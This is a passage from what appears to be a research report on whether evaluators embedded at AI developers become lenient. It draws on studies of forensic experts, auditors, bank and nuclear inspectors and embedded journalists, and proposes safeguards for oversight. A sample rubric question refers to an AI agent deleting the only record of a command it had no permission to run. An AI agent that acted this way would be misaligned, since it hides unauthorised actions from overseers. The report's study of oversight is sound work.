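An evaluator also needs the developer to act on her findings, and people take criticism better from insiders. In an early experiment, Australians read comments about Australia from either another Australian or a foreigner. *Rules of engagement*, a study of reactions to criticism in public debate, summarises this line of research by Hornsey and colleagues. People were equally open to praise from insiders and outsiders, but more defensive when an outsider criticised them. According to Ireland (2024), people see outsiders' criticism as less constructive and less legitimate.

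This finding has held up fairly well. FORRT's *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a successful 2021 test by Thürmer and McCrea. They wrote that most of the classic studies were too small and relied on self-reports with no consequences. Their larger, preregistered experiment found the effect again. The effect was even stronger among bystanders, who objected more to an outsider's criticism even though it wasn't aimed at their group. People may therefore be enforcing a general rule that outsiders shouldn't criticise, as well as defending themselves.

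This is an advantage of embedding. An engineer who thinks of the evaluator as a colleague may fix a fault that he would dispute if he read about it in a memo from outside. Placing her inside the company may not be enough, because the engineer has to see her as an insider. She could also become afraid of losing her standing with the engineers, and that standing doesn't help her notice the fault in the first place.

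Criticism from insiders can also hurt more. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an earlier experiment by Rösler and colleagues in which participants received mostly negative feedback from their own group or from another. They reacted more emotionally and defensively when it came from their own group, perhaps because they cared more about what its members thought of them. An engineer might accept an embedded evaluator's finding as fair and still be upset by it, and the evaluator, unlike a remote one, would have to see the engineer the next day.

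### Clear evidence and explicit criteria

Professional evaluators work from evidence and often use a scoring rubric, which should leave less room for favouritism. The results of Bettencourt et al. offer some support for this. People favoured in-group members who had kept to the norms when the information was neutral or ambiguous, but on average they did not when it was clearly good or bad. Bettencourt et al. also cite an earlier meta-analysis by Kunda and Thagard, in which information about the individual affected judgments more overall than information about the group.

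A rubric could therefore help by replacing a vague question that leaves room for a charitable reading, such as "Was the agent hiding something?", with one that an evaluator can check, such as "Did the agent delete the only record of a command it had no permission to run?" But somebody has to decide which questions go into the rubric and how much each one counts. An evaluator who writes the rubric after getting to know the team could be lenient in those decisions, even if they then apply it with perfect consistency.

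Clear evidence didn't entirely remove the effect of group membership, either. Bettencourt et al. separately analysed groups that differed in status, excluding comparisons between men and women. When the information was good, judges from lower-status groups favoured their own members by d = 0.64, while judges from higher-status groups favoured outsiders by d = 0.24, and opposite biases like these can average out to nearly zero.

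The people in these studies also had little reason to be careful. Earlier research cited by Bettencourt et al. suggests that people pay more attention to individual evidence when they want to be accurate. Fewer than 3% of the studies Bettencourt et al. collected varied factors such as the motivation to be accurate, mood or power, so they could not test whether wanting to be accurate reduced the bias. An evaluator with a professional reputation at stake may be less biased than the people in these studies.

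There is even less evidence about the effect of having to justify a score. Dobbs and Crano found that justification had mixed effects, but their experiment concerned payments. A participant can defend a payment by appealing to fairness or loyalty, whereas an evaluator defending a severity rating must point to something in the transcript. That should make a biased rating harder to defend, but none of these experiments compared ratings made with and without a rubric, or required raters to cite evidence for each score. Until such experiments are done, the safest course is to write the rubric before the evaluator starts work at the host developer, when she has not yet made friends there who might influence her judgment.

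## Do professional evaluators lean towards the side that engages them?

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public with no training in the judgements they made. Forensic psychologists and auditors judge evidence for a living, follow professional rules and can lose work over a bad report. Researchers have tested whether these professionals still lean towards whoever engages them. Some of these experiments also help separate the possible effects of who pays the evaluator, what role she has and which group she belongs to.

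### Identical files, opposite sides

Some American states can keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends if experts think he is likely to offend again. The prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists, who often disagree with each other. Adversarial allegiance is psychologists' term for an expert's tendency to favour the side that hired her. This tendency is hard to measure in real trials because lawyers look for experts who already agree with them.

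Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, solved this problem with random assignment and deception. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two risk-assessment instruments if they would come back a few weeks later to score offenders' files for pay. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 signed up and 108 returned. The same lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He talked for 15 minutes and made mildly partisan remarks, for example that not every sex offender is likely to reoffend. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts received $400 whichever side they were on, and the lawyer hinted that more paid work might follow.

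The experts then scored up to four offenders from real court, prison and psychological records, without knowing that everyone had the same files. Only four experts guessed that the case was fake, and the researchers discarded their scores.

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) gives a score out of 40 for psychopathic traits such as superficial charm. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending, mostly from facts such as age and criminal record, with a maximum score of 12. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores on both. The effect sizes in this table come from *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024), and the percentages from Pacific Standard.

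| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides (d) | 0.55 to 0.85 where significant | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| Pairs of opposing experts with a large gap in the expected direction | 29% | 18–20% |

A large gap here means more than two standard errors of measurement, which is about six points on the PCL-R. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs.

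Even so, nobody could have identified a biased expert from her score, because the two sides' scores overlapped. In one case, prosecution experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and defence experts from about 17 to 34, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013). The researchers found no link between the bias and experience, specialty or attitudes to sex offenders. The experts thought other people were more vulnerable to it, and those in the public sector, for example, suspected private practitioners. An embedded evaluator's sincere belief that she is impartial is therefore weak evidence that she is.

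The experiment had no neutral group, so the effect sizes measure the difference between the two sides' experts, who may all have leaned towards the side that engaged them. If both groups leaned equally, each would differ from a neutral expert by about half as much, or d = 0.28 to 0.43 on the PCL-R. In the made-up incident from earlier sections, a bias of this size would cut the share of evaluators who send it to the board from 31% to between 22% and 18%.

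The researchers varied which side each expert worked for. Both sides paid the same fee, but the hint of future work gave each expert a financial reason to please her own side. The experiment therefore cannot show how experts would behave with no money at stake.

The gap was larger in real trials. Short describes an earlier study by Murrie's team of 23 sexual violence trials in Texas, in which prosecution experts gave higher PCL-R scores than defence experts (d = 1.03). Longer contact with the lawyers and selection may each explain some of the difference. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that those more opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

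Selection matters for embedded evaluators too, because a developer that invited only sympathetic evaluators would get lenient reports even if working inside the company didn't change their views.

### Why structure helped, and where it stopped helping

Palo Alto University, which trains forensic psychologists, attributes the larger gap on the PCL-R to that test's reliance on clinical inference. An expert has to interpret a file to decide whether a man is superficially charming, but she can count his convictions. This evidence from working professionals supports the previous section's advice to replace questions about an agent's motives with questions about what it did.

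But the PCL-R is a standardised instrument, and in research settings two experts who score the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time, Pacific Standard reports. They agree much less when they work for opposing sides. An evaluation team that checks its rubric by comparing its own graders' scores could therefore be misled. If the graders are all embedded with the same developer, they may agree closely because they all lean the same way.

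Experts also decide how to present a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a study of 109 forensic evaluators. Those who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to choose comparison groups and time periods that made the risk look as high as possible. Evaluators employed by state agencies reported scores more like prosecution experts than like defence experts, even though salaried evaluators don't rely on clients for each case. The evaluators weren't randomly assigned to their jobs, so they may have held their views before they were hired.

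A recent German experiment did include a neutral group. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess the credibility of an allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants first read a letter and a summary of a phone call from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and then all read the same ambiguous file. The groups therefore differed in both their role and the account of the case they read first, but not in financial incentive, because participants received a small voucher whose value did not depend on their side.

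The side participants worked for had no statistically significant effect on the credibility ratings, although the result was close to significance (p = 0.06). It did affect which evidence they called most important. Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the victim's lawyer. On average, participants working for the court fell between the two, but did not differ significantly from either.

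Half the participants also used a structured method from intelligence analysis. They listed the evidence in a grid, marked whether each item fitted each hypothesis, and favoured the hypothesis with the fewest items against it. This didn't significantly change their ratings or the evidence they emphasised. They still chose which evidence went into the grid, and the bias appeared in that choice. The Static-99R, by contrast, specifies which facts the expert looks up. This suggests that in AI evaluation, it matters who chooses the transcripts as well as how strictly evaluators grade them.

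The effect is also less dependable than the American results suggest. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier projects that tried to make people lean towards one side, using the same materials and letters. Sauerland and colleagues succeeded, but Arbiyah and colleagues did not.

### Do auditors believe their own reports?

An evaluator who softens a report to please a client might still know the truth and could tell it in confidence. But if her private opinion has also changed, asking her in confidence won't help. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested which of these happens.

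One experiment began with 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor considered five accounting problems with no clear answer under American rules. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half imagined that an outside investor had hired them. Those in the company group approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor group, a gap of roughly d = 0.37. When the auditors gave their own view of the right figures, the company group was somewhat more favourable to the company, but the difference was not significant.

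No company paid anyone, and nobody had to defend an answer to a client. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the auditors had recently left Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after being convicted of obstructing justice. Both facts probably made them more careful, so even a small gap is notable.

The second experiment had 112 paid volunteers, in groups of four. In each group, one person wanted to buy a fictional company, another wanted to sell it, and each had an agent. The agents advised their clients openly and then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if that estimate came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors.

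The private estimates were still far apart. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them, but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

The researchers also paid some agents a flat fee, some a share of the client's gains, and some a small payment plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards as "future business". The form of payment made no significant difference to the private estimates, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. But with only 56 agents, or about nine for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Field trials that change who pays the auditor are a better test of whether money matters.

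The hope of future business affected the advice that agents gave their clients. Only 17% of the agents who had this hope endorsed the client's valuation as it stood, compared with about half of the others. Most of the changes they suggested went further in the client's favour. Agents who hope to be hired again may be especially eager to help.

In a third experiment, all agents received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and only exchanged paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The agents' roles again produced a large gap in their private estimates ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), but closeness had no significant effect. Agents who never met their clients showed a bias of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, though this difference could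 be due to chance (p = 0.11). The closest contact tested was a few minutes of conversation, so the experiment didn't measure the effect of sharing an office for months.

These agents had a partisan job, whereas an embedded evaluator's job is to find faults. The auditors in the first experiment are a closer comparison, because their duty was the same whoever hired them, and their bias was much smaller. But the second and third experiments suggest that a confidential second opinion from the same evaluator is a poor safeguard against leniency. She could disclose concerns she had chosen not to publish, but her private opinion would still be too lenient if working for the developer had biased her own judgment.

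### A group of auditors as a counterweight

Bazerman and two co-authors argued in 1997 that auditors who work closely with a client cannot stay objective, however honest they are. In *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game*, King (2002) objected that auditors also belong to teams and firms, whose influence may counter the client's.

King had business students play a game. A "manager" decided how much of an investor's money to steal, and an "auditor", who received a flat fee, had to predict the amount. Auditors who trusted a dishonest manager risked paying damages. The auditors learned what their manager had been doing only after many rounds, just as real auditors may not find out for years.

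King varied two things. Some managers could build up a reputation for honesty in a few rounds that cost them nothing, and could then send messages promising to behave. Some auditors became a team. They introduced themselves, wore name tags, chose a team name and worked on a quiz together. They also knew that the name of the auditor with the highest damages would go up on a board. King's working paper of 2000 gives the results, with 11 pairs of students in each condition:

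| | Auditors chose the most trusting option | Managers stole the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| No contact, no team | 42% | 46% |
| Contact with the manager | 68% | 62% |
| Team of auditors | 31% | 34% |
| Both | 48% | 51% |

Contact with managers made auditors much more trusting, and managers took advantage of that trust. Belonging to a team offset most of this effect. Auditors had the same role and fee in every condition, so neither can explain the differences.

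However, the team treatment combined membership with the threat of public embarrassment, so the experiment doesn't show which had the effect. The percentages come from about 200 decisions in each condition by only 11 auditors. When King counted each student once, the pattern was the same but the statistical evidence was weaker.

An embedded evaluator might get similar protection from colleagues at her own organisation who read her drafts and would be embarrassed by a missed flaw. She would probably get less if she worked alone at the host developer and reported back only at the end. The team would also have to stay separate from the host, because if its members all spent their days with the host's engineers, they might come to trust the same people.

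### Auditors who identify with the client

Other researchers have measured client identification, the degree to which auditors see the audited organisation as part of who they are. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, note that an American standards board listed familiarity with the client as a threat to independence, but that auditors need this familiarity to understand the client at all. The same dilemma applies to embedding. According to *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action*, Bamber and Iyer found that auditors who identified more with a client were more inclined to give in to its position. Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, reached a similar conclusion from the answers of 141 auditors at smaller Swedish firms, and also linked identification to other behaviour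 that lowers audit quality.

Surveys like these can't show what causes what. An auditor may come to feel close to a client because the two have agreed for years, or may agree with it because its accounts are good.

Experiments provide better evidence. Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, argues that auditors can quickly come to identify strongly with a client. He ran two experiments in which auditor and client had no shared history. Auditors who identified more strongly with the client, because they shared its values, agreed more with the accounting treatment it wanted. The effect went away when Bauer made the auditors more aware of their professional identity, which also made them more sceptical. His earlier dissertation, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, contains one experiment with a similar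 result and another that was inconclusive.

Shared values are a particular concern in AI safety, because an evaluator may have chosen this work for the same reasons the host's safety team did. She could identify with them before she starts working there.

In three studies, closeness or pressure went with greater strictness:

- Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012), in *The effects of employer and client identification*, compared external auditors with internal auditors, who are employees of the company they check. External auditors who identified more with the company judged weaknesses in its financial controls more leniently, but internal auditors who identified more with it judged them more strictly.

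- Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, distinguished identification from commitment to a client, and found that the two had opposite effects on objectivity. Identification weakened it and commitment strengthened it.

- Koch and Salterio found that auditors with more affinity for a client asked for smaller corrections to its accounts, but that auditors pushed back when the pressure from the client felt too intense, Newswise reports.

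An internal auditor who cares about her company may want to fix a weakness before it does damage, while an external auditor may not want to hurt a client she likes. An embedded evaluator has access similar to an internal auditor's but an outside employer, so it is hard to say which she would resemble. She may act like an internal auditor when she privately warns the host's engineers about a flaw, since the warning helps them. If she has a finding to publish that could embarrass those engineers, she may act more like an external auditor.

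Professional identity seems to help insiders as well. *Organizational identity, professional identity salience and internal auditors' assessments* (Burt and Libby, 2021) reports an experiment with internal auditors. Among those who identified strongly with their organisation, a more salient professional identity led them to rate problems with its controls as more severe. Of these experiments, this one is closest to an embedded evaluator's task of rating how severe a flaw is.

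A written reminder of duty may not be enough, though. Short had participants read a police interrogation along with material from one side's lawyers. Participants' views shifted towards that side, both on whether the suspect was guilty and on how coercive the interrogation was. In a second experiment, some participants also read about an expert witness's duty to the court, but this made no difference. With only 38 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Reading about a duty may also have less effect than belonging to a profession that enforces it.

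AI evaluators do not yet have a profession like accounting, which has licences, exams and a code of conduct that can end the career of anyone who breaks it. California will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, but registration alone won't give them a shared idea of what a good evaluator refuses to do. Until they have one, evaluators' own employers will have to provide most of the protection against favouring the side that engages them.

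### When the host developer does not pay

Evaluators can lean towards a side without being paid to. Moore's agents did so on a flat fee, even though they could earn more by being accurate, and King's auditors trusted managers who gave them nothing. An evaluation group that takes no money from the host developer has removed one source of bias, but its staff may still be biased.

The size of the remaining bias is much less certain. The largest effects come from people who worked for one of two opposing sides, whereas an embedded evaluator should not represent anyone. The gap was d = 0.37 in Moore's first experiment, where professionals had the same duty whoever engaged them. But one group still imagined that the company had hired them, so a somewhat smaller bias seems a reasonable guess for an unpaid evaluator who has just joined a developer.

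Few studies have tested the effect of group membership alone on professionals. One auditing dissertation, *The effects of group affiliation and expectation formation on judgment skepticism*, found that group affiliation did not significantly change how much people disagreed with earlier work, although it did affect their confidence. People disagreed more if they had formed their own expectations before reading that work. An embedded evaluator could likewise write down what she expects from a monitor before reading the host's assessment of it. None of these researchers tested professionals who had a neutral task, worked for an outside employer and sat among the people they were judging.

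An evaluator who receives no fee may still hope the host will invite her organisation back, and an invitation may matter as much to a small nonprofit as a contract does to an accounting firm. In Moore's second experiment, the hope of future business changed what agents told their clients but had no clear effect on what they privately believed. If evaluators respond similarly, the hope of another invitation would mostly affect the wording of the report. A guaranteed term of access, which the host could not shorten after a harsh finding, would address that hope.

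## What happens when inspectors work inside the organisations they inspect?

In the experiments described so far, people rarely had more than a few minutes' contact with those they judged. Some inspectors spend years inside one organisation. Their records are messier than experimental data, but they come from professionals whose work has real consequences.

Inspectors at nuclear plants and large banks work for public agencies, which makes them a closer match for embedded evaluators than the people who certify aircraft on behalf of the American regulator, many of whom work for the manufacturer.

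### Government inspectors with a desk on site

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has at least two full-time inspectors with an office on site at every American nuclear plant, according to its *Resident Inspector*. Its predecessor began a trial of on-site inspectors in 1974. The NRC had twenty inspectors at plants in 1978, expanded the programme faster after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and had inspectors at every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

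Resident inspectors usually live near the plant. The NRC (2022) discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees, makes them disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors, and reassigns them after at most seven years. The NRC says they also inspect other plants "to enhance objectivity". Seeing other plants makes them less likely to accept their own plant's habits as normal.

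These rules show that the NRC worries about inspectors getting too close to a plant, but not how often it happens. Inexperience is also a risk. When NRC staff (1997) weighed objectivity against continuity of expertise, resident inspectors had less experience on average than in the past, and more of them had left the programme in each of the previous four years. A fault may be missing from a plant's record because a new inspector didn't notice it or because an experienced one excused it, and the record alone wouldn't show which.

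Inquiries into bank supervision offer more direct evidence of deference. Examiners in a large bank can interview its managers, watch its operations and read detailed records as they need them. They then rate the bank, and a bad rating can stop it from paying dividends or buying a competitor.

After the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study risks to the financial system as a whole. Beim (2014) told a Senate committee that the request came in the late spring of 2009. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), several people told the review that supervisors had deferred too much to banks and so had been less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officers at the New York Fed asked Beim to remove the remark, and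 he refused.

METR's evaluator also spent three weeks inside Anthropic. But the remark is one person's impression, and the staff spoke after a crisis, when everyone knew supervision had failed. Interviews also cannot show whether examiners working from the Fed's own offices would have been tougher.

The review also suggested a reason for the deference. Bloomberg News reports that examiners inside the banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped. This fits the expected-reciprocity explanation of favouritism, because examiners can go easy on bankers whose documents they need even if they aren't fond of them.

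Bank examiners should be freer to criticise the banks they inspect than AI evaluators are to criticise developers, because a bank can't respond to a harsh report by not inviting the regulator back. Charnock and colleagues cite federal rules that provide for inspection inside banks and nuclear plants, whereas AI developers have let evaluators in by choice. If examiners deferred to banks despite this protection, guaranteeing embedded evaluators access for a fixed term would probably not remove all of their deference to developers.

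Poor records can make inspectors' deference hard to detect. *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which had about 720 examiners for the largest national banks. The OCC did not require examination teams to document the internal discussions, or the conversations with a bank, that led to important decisions, and it required them to delete drafts of key documents. If an examiner had softened a finding after talking to the bank, a reviewer would have had little chance of noticing. GAO made nine recommendations, and the OCC agreed with one and disagreed with five.

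A later GAO report warned that case managers for large banks at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, could form close relationships with the banks' management. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* adds that several examiners said FDIC managers had overridden their assessments without consulting the examination team or giving adequate reasons. Those examiners may have judged the banks impartially but been unable to get their judgement into the final rating. The same could happen at an evaluation group if the person who negotiates access with a developer also edits the embedded evaluator's report.

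### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the certification of new aircraft to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated, as Good Morning America explains. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives have permission to act for the FAA in checking whether systems and designs meet its requirements, according to AirInsight. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the practice as nearly universal among manufacturers.

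Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation* (2020) blames Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, its management for a lack of transparency, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight".

They also found several cases in which authorised representatives had not given the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. Business Jet Traveler reports that, in some instances, a representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but had not passed them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

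An embedded evaluator could make a milder version of this mistake. She might mention a flaw to the engineers responsible, hear that they will look into it, and consider the matter closed. Her own organisation could prevent this by having her report every serious flaw to it on the day she finds it, even if the host developer has promised a fix.

A Senate Commerce Committee report on aviation whistleblowers describes an engineer named Kucera who had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing General Electric's engines to pass those tests. Having an outside employer would not fully protect an AI evaluator from a similar conflict. If she helps the developer's engineers repair a monitor and then tests the repaired version, she is partly assessing her own work.

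The 737 MAX inquiry also found that some of the regulator's own staff deferred to Boeing. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Much as in the FDIC examiners' accounts, the experts had reached the less convenient conclusion. Inspectors with an outside employer can report bad news more easily because the company can't dismiss them, but their superiors may not back them.

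An inquiry into a disaster cannot show how well self-certification usually works. Nearly every aircraft manufacturer certifies some of its own work, and most aircraft don't crash. Investigators who looked as hard at a safe aircraft might have found some of the same conflicts of interest. Those who investigated Boeing also could not know whether FAA staff, who knew less about the design, would have noticed what Boeing's representatives noticed.

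### What happens when the same auditor comes back

Factory audits allow a more systematic comparison. Western brands pay auditing companies to check their suppliers for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

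The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The expected number fell to 6.2, or 4% fewer, when someone on the team had audited the same factory before, which happened in 15% of audits. The standard deviation was 5.6, so the effect is only about d = 0.05. In the made-up incident from earlier sections, a bias of this size would reduce the share of evaluators who report it to the board from 31% to about 29%.

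An auditor can only return to a factory from its second audit onwards, and factories tend to improve over successive audits. Second audits found nearly one violation fewer than first audits, and fourth audits found 2.8 fewer. Short and colleagues therefore compared each factory with itself over time and adjusted for how many audits it had already had. The fall in violations was several times larger than the effect they were looking for, so an imperfect adjustment could have distorted the result. However, the result was very similar when they left out every factory's first audit.

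The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and to give each team a qualified leader. The assignments were not random, but the company had no obvious reason to send returning auditors to factories that were about to improve.

The study cannot show why returning auditors reported less. They may have become friendly with the managers, or looked for the same problems as last time and missed new ones. An embedded evaluator could likewise keep testing the part of a monitor she understands best. A colleague's list of untested areas would help with that habit but would do little to reduce any bias from friendship.

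Other factors mattered at least as much. Audits found 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent, rather than the brand, paid for them. Each additional training course taken by the team's best-trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations found, so two courses would roughly offset the effect of a returning auditor. These auditors left after each visit, so the 4% figure may understate the effect of working in the same building every day.

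### Reporters who lived with soldiers

Some journalists have had much closer contact with the people they report on. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its military placed more than 600 reporters with combat units. The reporters ate, slept and travelled with the soldiers and relied on them for protection.

In *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues compared 291 articles from four American newspapers. The articles covered the first five days of ground operations in Iraq in 2003 and in the earlier Afghanistan and Gulf campaigns. Four coders rated each article's tone towards the military from 1 to 7. Embedded reporters' articles were more favourable, averaging 4.27 against 3.42 for other reporters' articles. The published averages and standard deviations imply an effect of about d = 1.0, roughly twenty times the effect in the factory audits. Embedded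 reporters also portrayed the soldiers as more trustworthy (4.66 against 3.92 out of 5).

Pfau and colleagues suggest that the reporters came to like the soldiers and absorbed some of the military's values. One correspondent said of his unit, "We know these people." The articles came from the first days of the invasion, so the difference in coverage appeared early, although many reporters had already trained at military camps.

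But the study probably overstates how much embedding changed the reporters' judgement:

- The two groups were describing different things. An article about a tired young soldier will usually sound warmer than one about strategy, even if both reporters have the same opinion of the army.

- The sample sizes indicate that the comparison pooled all three wars, so some of the gap could reflect differences between them. Those are unlikely to explain all of it, because the average tone for each war varied only from 3.50 to 3.90.

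- The coders were public affairs staff from the Department of Defense. The researchers point out that a bias towards the military would have raised the scores of both groups. However, the coders also worked out from each article whether its author was embedded, so they could have let that influence how they rated its tone.

Evaluators don't depend on engineers for their lives, which is another reason not to expect such a large effect at an AI company.

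The study's other finding may apply better to AI evaluators. On a five-point scale of how much an article focused on particular people and events rather than the wider context, embedded reporters' articles averaged 4.56 and other reporters' averaged 2.82. Similarly, an evaluator who sits with the monitoring team might write an excellent account of one monitor but never ask which of the company's agents run without any monitoring. Her report could then leave readers too reassured even if nothing in it was too lenient.

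Although some reporters were embedded in military units, newspaper coverage of the Iraq invasion as a whole was no more favourable than coverage of the earlier wars. Other reporters were still writing from outside the units. Readers could compare the two kinds of report, whereas readers of an AI assessment usually have only one.

### Why fewer reported faults can mean several things

The number of faults in an inspector's report depends on how many faults exist, what share of them the inspector notices, and what share of those she reports:

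reported faults = actual faults × share noticed × share reported

Leniency lowers the last of these (or the severity she gives each fault), but working on site can change all three. In this made-up example, a visitor and two resident inspectors assess the same plant:

| | Actual faults | Share noticed | Share reported | Reported faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 20 | 50% | 100% | 10 |
| Lenient resident | 20 | 75% | 80% | 12 |
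| Strict resident, after staff have fixed some faults | 12 | 75% | 100% | 9 |

The lenient resident reports the most faults because she sees many more than the visitor does, so her list is longer even though she overlooks a fifth of them. The strict resident reports the fewest because the staff knew she was there and fixed eight faults before she wrote anything down. Judging the inspectors by their totals would therefore make the lenient resident seem stricter than the strict one.

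Agencies also choose where to send inspectors. If they send more of them to large or troubled sites, inspectors will report more faults there even if they are lenient. If they let their most trusted inspectors stay longest, the effects of experience and familiarity will be hard to tell apart.

*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows how much room this leaves for interpretation. It uses confidential records of 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies, the firms that own banks. Examiners rate these companies from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). The paper predicts each rating from the company's previous rating and its financial data, then measures how far the examiner's rating was from the prediction.

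Examiners who worked on site departed from the prediction by 0.027 of a grade more than those who worked remotely, which is 12% of the average departure. Examiners based at least 50 miles away departed from it by 0.033 of a grade less than those based nearer. Beyhaghi and colleagues conclude that examiners learn things on site that are not in the public data. They support this with the finding that the effect of working on site was concentrated among privately held companies, about which the public knows least.

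But these figures measure only how far examiners depart from the prediction, not in which direction, so they don't distinguish an examiner who discovers a hidden problem from one who goes easy on a likeable manager. An examiner can also be lenient more easily when there is little public data to check her judgement against, so the result for private companies is also consistent with leniency.

The share of bad loans at banks with unexpectedly mild ratings later rose by about 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.3%. These banks should have done well if examiners had rated them mildly because they had learned something reassuring. Either the examiners had been too generous or the mild ratings encouraged the banks to take more risks. The result doesn't show that working on site caused any generosity, because the researchers did not report it separately for on-site and remote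 examinations.

Differences between individual examiners were larger than the effect of location. An examiner who was one grade stricter than another at other banks tended to be about a quarter of a grade stricter at the next one. *Noisy Experts* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) also found that an examiner's identity helped to predict a bank's rating when the bank's finances were held constant. An AI developer that hosts a single evaluator may therefore get a mild report because she is generally lenient, even if she has not grown fond of the staff. Comparing one embedded evaluator with one outside evaluator would reveal very little about the effect of embedding.

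### Whether being there improves detection and conduct

Several studies suggest that closer inspection makes banks safer. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who found that when regulators closed local offices, leaving examiners further from the banks they supervised, oversight weakened and the banks took more risk. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of near and distant banks, because it compares the same banks before and after the closures. If familiarity had made local examiners lenient, any strictness gained from the extra distance was too small to make up for the weaker oversight.

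Inspection can also change how the inspected organisation judges itself. Banks rate the risk of their own loans, and Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, found signs that these ratings start out too favourable. Regulators picked loans for examination partly at random, and examination made the ratings less inflated. Ratings also improved on other loans at the same bank, perhaps because the bank had learned from the examination. An AI developer might similarly grade its own incidents more strictly after an evaluator challenged a few of its grades. The study doesn't show whether the evaluator would need to work inside the developer to have this effect.

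Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) published a statement against letting nuclear plants carry out some inspections themselves, on the ground that the NRC's inspectors find problems the plants don't. That is a reason to have independent inspectors, whether resident or visiting.

Inspectors may find it easier to notice a problem than to act on it. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors foresaw most bank failures with high accuracy and played an important part in making troubled banks admit their losses. Staff quoted in Beim's review thought supervisors had been too timid both in looking for problems and in pressing banks to fix them. An evaluation group that wants to catch deference should therefore keep a dated list of everything its embedded evaluator notices, and check how many items reach the final report at their original severity.

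## What does the record of embedded AI evaluators show?

AI companies have hosted embedded evaluators for less than a year, so there is far less evidence than for banks or nuclear plants. METR took part in all four of the best-documented assessments, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. OpenAI has also agreed to host three other organisations, but their work had only just begun by early December 2026.

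### From the first pilot to the November agreements

The first case was the three-week pilot at Anthropic, which METR reported on 26 March.

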